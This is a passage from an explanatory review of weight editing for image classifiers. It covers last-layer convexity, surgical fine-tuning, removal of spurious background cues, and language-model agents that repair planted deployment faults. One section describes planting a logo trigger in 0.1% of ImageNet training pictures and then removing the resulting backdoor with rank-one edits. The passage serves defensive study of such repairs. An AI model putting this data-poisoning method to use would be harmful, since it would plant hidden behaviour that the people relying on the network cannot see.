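L(W_β) ≤ (1 − t)L(W_α) + tL(W′) ≤ L(W_α).

The second step holds because W′ has the lowest loss, so L(W′) ≤ L(W_α). The loss therefore never rises from W to W′. If training stops short of a minimum or overshoots it, the loss may fall and then rise along this path, but it can't exceed the higher of its values at W and W′.

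The proof is about loss, but accuracy can fall even as loss falls. Suppose a two-class head has one adjustable weight, w, and is edited using three images. The correct class leads by −w on each of the first two images and by 10w on the third, and a negative lead means the head picks the wrong label.

| Weight | Lead in the first two pictures | Lead in the third | Total loss | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
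| w = −1 | 1 | −10 | 10.6 | 2 of 3 |
| w ≈ 0.21 (minimum) | −0.21 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1 of 3 |

The single large error accounts for most of the loss at the start. Removing it introduces two narrow errors, so the loss falls to its minimum while the number of correct labels halves.

The proof also fails for inner layers. A change to an inner layer passes through non-linear steps before it reaches the scores, so the loss is generally not convex in that layer's weights. The proof therefore does not explain the smooth curves that Brown and colleagues found experimentally for inner layers.

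The proof also doesn't cover shifted images. W′ minimises the loss on the editing examples, but the loss on sketches has a different minimum, so it may rise from the first step towards W′. For a last-layer edit, convexity limits that rise. The loss on sketches at α = 0.5 is at most the average of its values at the original weights and at W′, so half the edit adds at most half as much loss as the full edit. But this limit again applies only to loss, and half the edit could cause more than half of the full edit's drop in accuracy.

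### Which layers suit which shift

Updating only part of a network requires choosing which part. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared parts by tuning one block of layers at a time on a small set of labelled images with a given shift, then testing the network on new images with the same shift. The experiments in the table used ResNets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

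| Shift | No tuning | All weights | Best single block | Which block worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| New subgroups of the same classes (Living-17) | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | A middle block |
| New subgroups of the same classes (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | A middle block |
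| CIFAR-10 with its labels in reverse order | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |

In every row, tuning one well-chosen block beat tuning the whole network, though by less than a point in two of them. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that noise and blur change the pixels but not how shapes relate to classes, so the later layers don't need tuning. They explain label shifts similarly: the features can stay the same because only the labels change.

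They illustrate this with a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where φ is a simple non-linear function. If a corruption turns every input x into Ax and A has an inverse, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only v may not be enough, since the first layer may already have discarded the necessary information. If the correct outputs are all multiplied by t instead, replacing v with tv is enough. Real corruptions fit the first case only roughly. Coarse pixelation, for example, destroys details that no inverse can recover.

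Lee and colleagues also prove that with too few examples, tuning both layers can do worse than tuning only the first. The last layer adjusts to the new examples and stops fitting features missing from them. In their experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage of tuning only the first block appeared with as little as one image per class and shrank with more images. Most edits use very few images, which is when restricting the update should help most.

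The damage from unrestricted updates can also build up. In another experiment, a network updated itself on unlabelled ImageNet-C images one at a time and kept each change. Accuracy was 46.5% without updates. Updating all the weights reduced it to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

Results for a CLIP ViT-B/16 also depended on the shift. On medical images from different hospitals, tuning only the first layer (patch embedding) reached 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning all weights. On satellite images from different regions and times, tuning only the last three blocks reached 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for tuning all weights.

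These experiments measure how well a network adapts to a shift it has been tuned on. Brown and colleagues instead asked how much accuracy a network keeps on shifts that played no part in the edit. The best layer for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other. For example, a new first block that undoes fog could distort clear photographs, and the main results of Lee and colleagues do not test for this. An edit for snowy roads doesn't fit neatly into Lee and colleagues' categories, because snow changes the pixels, but only those of one object. Santurkar and colleagues got better results from later layers.

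Trying every block takes one training run per block. As a shortcut, Lee and colleagues divide the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and let layers with a high ratio change faster. In a single run, this method matched or beat tuning all weights equally on seven datasets, but on most of them it was less accurate than tuning the best single block.

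## Can an edit stop a classifier relying on backgrounds and other misleading cues?

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether an image classifier relies on backgrounds. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures made by pasting birds onto scenes of land or water. The background is a spurious cue because it matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The other 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the usual way. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training pictures. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination it handled worst, was only 74.9%.

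An edit that removes the background cue should help a classifier recognise a duck in a forest, but it may make the classifier less accurate in ordinary scenes. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures, so it is useful evidence when the bird is small or half hidden. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seagull, which is easier to recognise over the sea, and argue that users should be able to choose how much of a cue to remove.

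### Retraining only the head

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the network on the same birds against a plain grey background to find out whether it had learned to recognise birds at all.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, land and water scenes | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

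Even the network trained without any mismatched pictures recognised the birds about as well as the other networks once the background was removed. Each class score was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The backbone therefore supplies good bird features, but the head gives the background features too much weight.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the backbone, discards the head and trains a new one on pictures in which all four combinations are equally common. On Waterbirds this took about 500 pictures. The head takes 2,048 features as input, so training includes a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, or to 87.7% without the penalty. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new head relies less on a cue that usually works. Retraining more of the network from scratch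 on the balanced pictures did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% when the last block of layers was retrained and 35.6% when all layers were.

Last-layer retraining depends on a good backbone. When the backbone had trained on Waterbirds alone, without starting from ImageNet weights, a new head reached only 53.9%. The method also needs mismatched pictures, in which the cue points to the wrong class. With a backbone trained without any, a new head still reached 89.9% worst-group accuracy, but only because the head's own training set contained them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) leaves last-layer retraining out of a comparison without mismatched pictures, on the grounds that it is known to fail there. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) found that all but one of the rival methods it tested did worse without them. A model can instead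 be taught to ignore backgrounds beforehand. *Birds of a Feather* did this with CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP2, and kept worst-group accuracy above 90% even when every training picture had a matching background.

### Changing one weight

Hakemi and colleagues keep the old head and change a single weight per class. They treat the misleading cue as a hidden sub-class, such as "water background" within "waterbird", and try to delete it.

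To find the right weight, they copy the network and train only a new head on the copy, this time to recognise backgrounds. They then score each weight in that head:

score = A × G × H(gradients) / H(activations).

A is the total activity of the weight's feature in pictures of the background in question. G is the total size of the loss gradient for that weight in the same pictures. The two entropies H measure how evenly the gradients and activations are spread over the classes. A feature that is active for only a few classes gets a higher score. The researchers then edit the matching weight in the original head. If w is a row of the head and w_j the chosen weight, the new value is

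w_j′ = −(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j.

This makes the new row perpendicular to the old one when −1 is added to the end of each. For the row (2, 1), the second weight becomes −(5 − 1 + 1)/1 = −5. The new row is (2, −5), and 2 × 2 + 1 × (−5) + (−1) × (−1) = 0.

But the cue can still affect the class's score despite the right angle. In the example, the weight goes from 1 to −5, so a feature that used to count for the class now counts heavily against it. The full change is usually too strong, so Hakemi and colleagues use the mixture r × w_j′ + (1 − r) × w_j. In the example, the weight reaches zero at r = 1/6. The best values of r were 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, apparently in per cent. In CelebA, the network classifies hair colour, and gender is the misleading cue. In a third test, MetaShift, the network trains on cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, then classifies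 both next to shelves.

| Test | Network | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 93.2% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 48.8% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 90.3% |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 94.1% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 97.1% |

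The ResNet averages are the worst-group accuracy plus the reported gap. On Waterbirds, the single weight did as well as a new head (93.2% against 92.9%), but it also lowered average accuracy by about four points. On CelebA, the new head did better, at 88.3%.

The user has to supply more than one weight. To train the copy's head, the researchers used 16,788 pictures for Waterbirds and 202,599 for CelebA. The search for the best r also requires some pictures with group labels, because it compares accuracy across groups, although the researchers list the method as needing no group annotations. If those were the test pictures, the results are somewhat optimistic. The method also works less well when a cue shares its features with something useful. In a network that sorted digits into odd and even, the researchers could make it forget every digit except 3, probably because 3 shares so many features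 with 8.

### Choosing the layer by attribution

Both methods assume that the head is the right place for a repair. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues instead choose which layer to edit based on the network's response to a pair of pictures, where x̃ contains the misleading cue and x is a cleaned copy. The rank-one edit then works like the snow edit, again without a mask, and makes that layer respond to x̃ as it does to x.

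The layer score builds on integrated gradients, a method for dividing a change in a network's output among its features. The algorithm blends x̃ gradually into x and records how sensitive the output f is to each feature along the way. Feature i of layer l, with the value h_i, receives the attribution

M_i = (h_i(x) − h_i(x̃)) × (average of ∂f/∂h_i along the blend).

The algorithm combines these attributions with the direction of the rank-one edit, C⁻¹k*, and takes the size of the result as the layer's score. It edits the highest-scoring layer for a fixed number of steps, then measures the remaining gap between f(x) and f(x̃) and the drop in ordinary accuracy. If the drop is within a limit set by the user, it keeps the edit and scores the layers again, which may lead it to pick a different layer, and continues until the gap is small enough.

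To check the scores, the researchers trained 12 networks with planted or natural cues and edited their layers one at a time. The highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in nine networks, and the best layer had one of the three highest scores in 11.

The mathematical case for the score is weaker than this record. To compare layers, the paper relies on a lemma that the attributions in every layer add up to f(x) − f(x̃). The lemma holds for pixels, which change at a steady rate during the blend. Features in inner layers generally don't change steadily, so their attributions can add up to a different total. For example, suppose a layer computes h = x², the output is f = h², and x goes from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, but the formula gives 2/3. The score also ignores sign, so a layer where the edit would widen the gap can score as high as one where it would narrow it.

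### Two doubtful arguments for the method

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also argue that rank-one edits are better suited to correcting a classifier's reliance on a planted cue than to adapting it to a new kind of image. Neither of the two lemmas they offer in support proves this, but their experiments do not depend on the lemmas.

Their claim, described earlier, that an edit does damage if the old keys cannot reproduce part of the new key k* rests on the first lemma. But in that case the matrix C is singular, so C⁻¹ does not exist and the formula needs a substitute. The proof uses (C + λI)⁻¹ with a positive λ, which is known as regularisation. Another common choice is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores the missing directions. The two substitutes give very different edits. As an example, we can delete the one rare key from the small memory used earlier to illustrate the rank-one formula, so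 that all four old keys are (1, 0) and the new key is (1, 1).

| Substitute for C⁻¹ | Direction of the edit | Share of the correction that reaches the old keys |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised, λ = 0.01 | (0.25, 100) | 0.25% |
| Pseudo-inverse | (0.25, 0) | 100% |

With the proof's own substitute and a small λ, the leftover part protects the old keys, contrary to the lemma's conclusion, because nearly all of the change goes into a direction those keys do not use. The change could still harm results on later pictures that do use that direction.

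The paper's remedy is to train on corrupted pictures too and include k* among the old keys, so by definition no part of k* lies outside their span. However, if C is already invertible, adding this one key only rescales C⁻¹k*, and for a linear layer the final edit is exactly the same. Adding the keys of many other corrupted pictures could change the edit.

The second lemma assumes that the expected squared error with m examples is at most δ/m, where δ reflects how varied the new images are, and concludes that an error below ε² requires m ≥ δ/ε². But an upper bound shows only that this many examples are enough. The true error could be far below the bound even with one example, so the lemma does not show that adapting to a new kind of image requires many examples.

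### Results with planted and natural cues

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks with a planted fault. In the first experiment, the researchers blended a faint Firefox logo into 0.1% of ImageNet's training pictures and labelled them all "tench", a kind of fish. The trained network classified most pictures with the logo as "tench". Attack success is the share of pictures with the logo that are classified this way.

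| Repair | Cleaned pictures | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.2% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning, last convolutional layer | 1 | 79.9% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuning, last convolutional layer | 20 | 21.9% | 68.4% |
| Rank-one edit, last convolutional layer | 1 | 3.0% | 67.9% |
| Rank-one edit, layers chosen by score | 1 | 1.6% | 66.8% |
| Rank-one edit, layers chosen by score | 20 | 0.1% | 68.8% |

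The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because both change the same layer and use one cleaned picture. The edit removed nearly all of the fault, while fine-tuning removed little. Choosing the layer by score added a smaller improvement and, with one picture, lowered ordinary accuracy by another point. On CIFAR-10, using one cleaned picture reduced attack success from 99.9% to 1.3% and hardly changed accuracy. The effect of a second logo was harder to remove from the ImageNet network, where attack success was still 6.2% after using one picture.

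These accuracy losses were capped at 3% in this test and 7% in the next. Santurkar and colleagues allowed a loss of only 0.25% in their tests of the rewriting method.

In the next test, the researchers made the logo a cue to the right answer by adding it to 60% of the training pictures of one ImageNet class and leaving the labels correct. Accuracy on that class was 91.7% for test pictures with the logo and 81.3% without it. After an edit with 20 cleaned pictures, the figures were 83.3% and 81.3%. The edit closed most of the gap by lowering accuracy on pictures with the logo. The remaining gap is equivalent to about one of the class's 50 validation pictures. After an edit with one cleaned picture, the gap was 4.2 points and overall accuracy fell from 69.0% to 67.5%.

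The skin-lesion test has the same pattern, with a cue that was already in the data. Some photographs of benign lesions in the ISIC collection contain coloured patches stuck to the skin, and a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B4, had learned to associate the patches with "benign". In ten photographs, the researchers manually covered each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

| Network | All pictures | Without patches | With patches |
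|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned pictures | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Edited with ten cleaned pictures | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The edit removed the 25 points of accuracy that the patches had supplied, so the network now does about equally badly with and without them. It is no better at judging skin than before. The edited network is still safer, because a patch next to a malignant lesion could otherwise have led to a false "benign". But a clinic that looked only at pictures resembling the training data would see accuracy on patched lesions fall sharply.

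On Waterbirds, editing a ResNet-34 with ten cleaned pictures raised its worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2% and left overall accuracy at 87.7%. The two last-layer methods reached 93% worst-group accuracy, but they started from a stronger ResNet-50 and used many more pictures. The two sets of results are also hard to compare because Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the worst group, reached only 63.6% in this comparison but 91.4% in the one by Kirichenko and colleagues.

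### Cues that spread, and cues that come in pairs

The best layer can also differ from one picture to the next. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a network on a picture with a cue and on a matched copy without it. They replaced the features at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. Replacing features in the early layers undid the cue's effect on the prediction. This typically stopped working 57% to 66% of the way through the network, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

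Their own correction replaces features at a layer chosen for each picture. It doesn't change the classifier's weights, but it needs a mask of the cue for every new picture. They compared it with last-layer retraining, averaging results across a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. "Helpful cue" means pictures in which the background points to the right class.

| Method, Waterbirds | Worst group | Helpful cue |
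|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 98.1% |
| New head | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Background removed from the picture itself | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Features replaced at a chosen layer | 93.8% | 97.2% |

The last column directly measures the drop in performance from losing a useful cue, which is only about a point for the better methods. Wang and Lu also report that predictions stay closer to the cue-free ones with their method than with a new head. Their score for this is only a rough guide, because an uncorrected network should score 1 by definition, but they list 0.89.

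Many pictures contain more than one cue. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 98.5% on pictures like those in training. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background was misleading, 10.1 when only the object was, and 61.4 when both were. A test that changes one cue at a time would therefore miss most of this drop. Removing one cue can also make a network more dependent on the other. Sebra, one of the methods compared, more than halved the loss from backgrounds, but its average loss from objects grew to 14.8 points, with large differences between runs. The paper's own method, Peel, used a list made by hand and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%.

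### Shifts that played no part in the edit

All these edits target a known cue, and most of the tests measure reliance on that same cue. Some evidence suggests that a repair carries over when the cue looks different. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues trained a network with the logo in several positions, then edited it using one picture with the logo at the bottom right. Attack success fell from over 99% to about 9% in three other positions, compared with 6.4% in the edited position. In the MetaShift test, the shelf background was new to the network, and the single-weight edit raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points. Neither study tested its edited networks on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or sketches.

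Kirichenko and colleagues trained new heads on a ResNet-50's features for the nine broad classes of the Backgrounds Challenge. A head trained on ordinary photographs scored 92% on objects against black backgrounds and 86% on objects against randomly mixed backgrounds. Training the head on mixed backgrounds improved both scores, as well as accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings, a kind of background the head had never seen. When the training set also included ordinary photographs, accuracy on such photographs fell only slightly. However, much of the reliance on backgrounds remained. The network still named the background's class instead of the object's for 11.2% of mixed pictures, down from 14.8%.

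On ImageNet-R, the gain was small and appeared only with all 45,000 mixed training pictures. A ViT-B/16 did not improve. This is expected, because a tattoo or an embroidery of a dog changes how the dog looks as well as its surroundings.

Texture is a more promising cue to remove for such images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head for all 1,000 classes on Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer has replaced the original textures.

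| Head of the ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Stylized pictures | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

The ImageNet-R figures are lower than the 36.1% given earlier for a ResNet-50, probably because this network could choose among all 1,000 classes. Training on both kinds of picture lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on ordinary photographs but raised it by 3.4 points on renditions and 0.9 on corrupted photographs, although the head had trained on neither of those test sets. Training on stylized pictures alone lowered accuracy by 11 points on ordinary photographs and also lowered it on corrupted ones. For a ViT-B/16, the combined training improved accuracy on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-R.

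## What happens when AI agents edit the weights?

People designed all the procedures described so far for computing weight changes. In November 2026, several research groups reported giving this job to language-model agents, which are programs built on models such as Claude or GPT that pursue a goal by calling software tools. The agent runs a network on some pictures, inspects its weights and internal features, writes new values into the weights without using gradient descent, and runs the network again to check the result. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the practice weight-space programming in a blog post on 2 November.

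In one of the MIT researchers' examples, the agent GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. The model had often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and the edit weakened the signal behind the repetition. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck like this, the best edit raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The researchers concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but may not be able to create one it lacks. Experiments on image classifiers raise the same issue, because some faults only block what a network can already do, while recognising an unfamiliar style may require something it never learned.

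### Edits on request

Ropinski and Kranz had agents carry out their three common requests: moving a concept, stopping a confusion and correcting a subgroup (here, sketches of one class). The networks started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on the dataset in question. For each request, the agent received five or eight pictures with the labels they should have, plus 64 reference pictures whose predictions should stay the same. It could see only the network's responses to the pictures, not the pictures themselves. It could run the network up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and make up to eight edits.

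The table shows Claude Opus 5.5's results on normally trained networks, averaged over eight or nine edits per row. "Success" is the share of targeted test pictures that got the requested label. "Side effect" is the share of other pictures whose label changed or, in the rows for the two kinds of correction, the share whose label went from right to wrong.

| Request | Dataset | Network | Success | Side effect | Accuracy before | Change in points |
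|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bird species | Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 51% | 10.1% | 87.5% | −5.1 |
| Move a bird species | Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 39% | 5.9% | 87.5% | −3.8 |
| Move a narrow class | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 71% | 3.5% | 86.9% | −2.8 |
| Move a narrow class | CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 84% | 2.9% | 93.1% | −3.0 |
| Stop a confusion | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 61% | 1.4% | 86.9% | −0.8 |
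| Stop a confusion | CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 62% | 0.4% | not recorded | −0.2 |
| Stop a confusion | Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | 45% | 1.4% | 91.2% | −1.0 |
| Correct sketches of one class | PACS | ResNet-18 | 78% | 5.7% | 88.6% | −3.4 |
| Correct sketches of one class | PACS | ViT-B/16 | 88% | 7.0% | 90.0% | −4.1 |

Li and colleagues' summary of the study says the edits left accuracy three to four points below that of the unedited network. The original paper gives the same range, but as an average over all nine settings. Opus's average losses across the four ways of training the networks ranged from 0.2 points for one of the confusions to 7.2 points for one set of sketch corrections. In the rows about moving a concept, part of the loss is the requested change itself, because accuracy is still scored against the old label. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes of equal size, so moving one accounts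 for up to about 0.8 of the 3.0 points the vision transformer lost.

The choice of agent also matters. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as Opus, but Gemma-4-26B, a smaller model with public weights, left the networks 10 to 18 points less accurate. Even Opus's first edit lowered accuracy by about ten points, though its later edits recovered much of this. Stopping an agent early may therefore leave the network much more damaged.

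Only the sketch requests involve unusual images, and they do not test distribution shift because the networks had already trained on sketches. The agent had to repair a weak subgroup within a familiar style. Ropinski and Kranz did not report how the edited networks performed on corrupted photographs, new styles or mismatched backgrounds. Their results therefore show that agents' edits usually reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, but not how much the edits reduce accuracy on the original task under distribution shift.

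### What the agents change

Li and colleagues also describe these edits as almost always rank-one changes to the final layer. Both main agents edited that layer in nearly every case (Opus in 296 of 308 edits and Astra in 291 of 292), but Ropinski and Kranz show that the changes were rank-one only for Opus. Opus typically changed the weights of 11 to 64 features in two rows of the head. Astra changed the weights of 638 of the 768 features in ViT-B/16 on average.

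Opus's usual edit resembles

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ,

where the term in brackets selects two rows, that of the target class t and that of the old class y. The vector d points from the average features of the reference pictures towards those of the pictures to be changed, and β sets the size of the step. The edit adds βd to the target's row and subtracts it from the old class's row. Unlike the rewriting formula behind the snow edit, this one has no matrix C to protect old features, so the only protection comes from the contrast with the 64 reference pictures.

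Suppose the pictures to be changed have average features (3, 1) and the reference pictures (1, 1). The two groups differ only in the first feature, so d is (1, 0). In the first group, the old class leads the target by 2, and the edit should make the target lead by 1. That is a total change of 3, so each of the two scores has to move by 1.5. The first feature averages 3 in this group, so β has to be 0.5. An unrelated picture of the old class might have a first feature of 2, with the old class leading by 1.5. The edit moves each of its two scores by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the target now leads by 0.5 and the network mislabels the picture.

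Sketches could be especially prone to this problem. When an agent corrects sketches of dogs, some of the features that distinguish those sketches from the reference pictures probably respond to pencil lines in general. The edit would then raise the "dog" score for sketches of other animals too. This could explain part of the side effects on PACS, but the study reports only one side-effect figure for all kinds of picture combined.

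### Training a network for later edits

Ropinski and Kranz also tried to make networks easier for agents to edit. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, repeatedly simulates an edit like the one above while the network trains. It builds a temporary head from four pictures of a concept, then tests whether this head assigns the target label to new pictures of the concept and leaves other predictions unchanged. The errors on both tests help adjust all the weights of the original network, and the method then discards the temporary head. They wanted the backbone to represent each concept in a few distinctive features or along one clean direction.

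An edit's score is its success minus its side effect. The average score over all nine settings rose from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus. Most of the gain came from Waterbirds and Entity-30, where ordinary networks were hardest to edit. The older method of Sinitsin and colleagues, which rehearses gradient steps instead, reached 0.71 and 0.68. With so few edits per setting, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

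The score can hide a loss of accuracy. For the sketch corrections on ViT-B/16, Opus scored about the same on the network given Edit-Ready Training (0.80) as on the ordinary one (0.81). But accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.4% on the Edit-Ready network, and from 90.0% to 85.9% on the ordinary one. Averaged over the nine settings, Opus's edits lowered accuracy by 3.9 points after Edit-Ready Training and 2.7 after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, however, Edit-Ready Training raised accuracy before editing by about four to six points, which made up for most of the later loss from editing.

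The agents' contribution is less clear. Ropinski and Kranz used six fixed editing scripts to select training methods. On ordinary ResNet-18 networks, the scripts averaged 0.36 to 0.39 on both Waterbirds and CIFAR-100. The agents did only slightly better on Waterbirds (0.40 and 0.41) but much better on CIFAR-100 (0.64 and 0.68). This comparison is rough because the scripts and agents edited different networks, and the scripts' average includes some weak ones.

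*Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) compares agents with fine-tuning on a related task, adding new classes to the head of a frozen vision model. With five pictures per class, the agents' edits beat fine-tuning on two of four datasets and matched it on the other two, but this advantage disappeared with ten pictures per class. The agents' programs can also run again without an agent.

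### Why a deployment fault is not a distribution shift

In those experiments, the request told the agent what was wrong. Li and colleagues instead planted faults that can occur when someone moves a model to a new software system, and the agent had to find them. Many of these faults have an exact inverse:

- Reversed colour channels. The picture arrives as blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. Putting the first layer's weights for the three colours in the same reversed order gives the same sums as before.
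- Inverted brightness. A pixel of value p arrives as 1 − p. For a weight w, the original product is wp = −w(1 − p) + w, so changing the sign of the weights and adding a constant restores it, except at the image borders in some convolutional networks.
- Flipped filters. A row of weights (1, 2, 3) has become (3, 2, 1), and flipping it again restores the original.

An exact repair restores the function the network computed before the fault, so the network labels every image, including sketches and foggy photographs, as it did then. Its ordinary accuracy and robustness both return, but the repair cannot make it more robust than it originally was.

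A sketch of a dog leaves out colour and texture, and editing a classifier's weights cannot restore them. A classifier that fails on sketches has to learn to recognise dogs by their outlines, and there may be no earlier version of it that could do so. Nobody knows in advance how accurate the best possible edit would be.

With a planted fault, this upper limit is known, and Li and colleagues use it to score each repair:

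recovery = (s_edit − s_fault) / (s_ref − s_fault).

Here s_ref, s_fault and s_edit are the accuracies of the fault-free, faulty and edited models. If a fault lowers accuracy from 75% to 45% and an edit raises it to 72%, recovery is 27/30 = 0.9. The researchers counted a recovery of at least 0.8 as a repair. The agent had no copy of the fault-free model. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the faulty model with the original first whenever the original is available, because this finds most conversion errors directly.

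### Repairing ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16

The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, and the test pictures came from ImageNetV2, the newer collection of ordinary photographs. For each faulty model, the agent had the weights, 500 labelled pictures and some unlabelled ones. It could run the network 50 times, on up to 500 pictures each time, but could not use gradients.

For comparison, the researchers chose several other methods before any agent ran. One tried every script in a library of known repairs, alone and in pairs, and kept the best result. Another, entropy minimisation, adjusted the network to make its predictions on unlabelled pictures more confident. A third fine-tuned all the weights on the labelled pictures. In the first round, the agent knew that a fault existed. These are median recoveries over three runs for some of the faults.

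| Fault | Network | Agent | Best scripts | Entropy minimisation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed colour channels | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Reversed colour channels | ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.03 | −0.61 |
| Flipped filters | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Flipped filters | ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.62 |
| Weights stored in the wrong axis order | ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
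| Shuffled input channels in one layer | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 | −0.20 |
| Shuffled input channels in one layer | ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.36 |

The agent repaired 41 of 42 faulty classifiers in this round, but it added nothing for reversed colour channels, which the script library covered. Entropy minimisation and fine-tuning treat a fault as a distribution shift, and they often recovered little of the lost accuracy. A negative recovery means the method made the faulty network worse.

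The agent did worse when it did not know whether a fault existed, some faults were small, and some models had two faults. It repaired 14 of 24 faulty classifiers and declared that four others had no fault. Those four were all ViT-B/16 networks that had lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points of accuracy. Such a loss is hard to detect from accuracy measured on 500 pictures, which has a margin of error of about four points.

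ResNet-50 provides a second source of evidence because its batch normalization layers store each feature's mean and variance from training. The agent can compare these with the values it measures on new images and look for the first layer where they no longer match. ViT-B/16 stores no such statistics. To test whether their absence caused the misses, Li and colleagues reran the ViT cases with and without feature statistics from the fault-free model.

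| 12 faulty ViT-B/16 cases | Repaired | Declared fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| With the extra statistics | 8 | 0 |
| Without them | 4 | 4 |

Three scripts given the same statistics repaired none of the 12. In one set of cases, the network had both shuffled channels and a flipped filter in its first layer. Even with the statistics, the agent never found the flipped filter in nine attempts. It usually stopped after dealing with the larger fault.

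### Unfamiliar faults and combined totals

After the main experiments, Li and colleagues used what they had learned to write a stronger repair script. On the fault types it was written for, in object detection and segmentation (giving every pixel in a picture a class), the script repaired 30 of 48 models, while the agent had repaired 33. The researchers then planted five new types of fault in a segmentation network, such as filters shifted by one position or pairs of classes with their weights exchanged. The agent repaired all 15 models with these faults, and the script repaired 4.

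The researchers deliberately chose faults that the script did not cover, and they acknowledge that five more rules would let it repair them. The agent's advantage is that nobody had to write those rules in advance. Fine-tuning also did well on two of the five fault types, with a median recovery of 0.91. The test included no vision transformer, the kind of model in which the agent had the most trouble noticing faults.

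Several totals in the study combine tasks. The table separates them, counting each run of the agent once.

| Task | Faulty models repaired | Faults missed | Fault-free models edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 67 of 90 | 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Segmentation | 49 of 57 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All three | 123 of 162 | 12 | 0 of 21 |

The agent never edited a fault-free model in 21 runs, which is encouraging because full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points. But even if the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13%. They provide less evidence than 21 independent runs would, because the 12 classification runs used only two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

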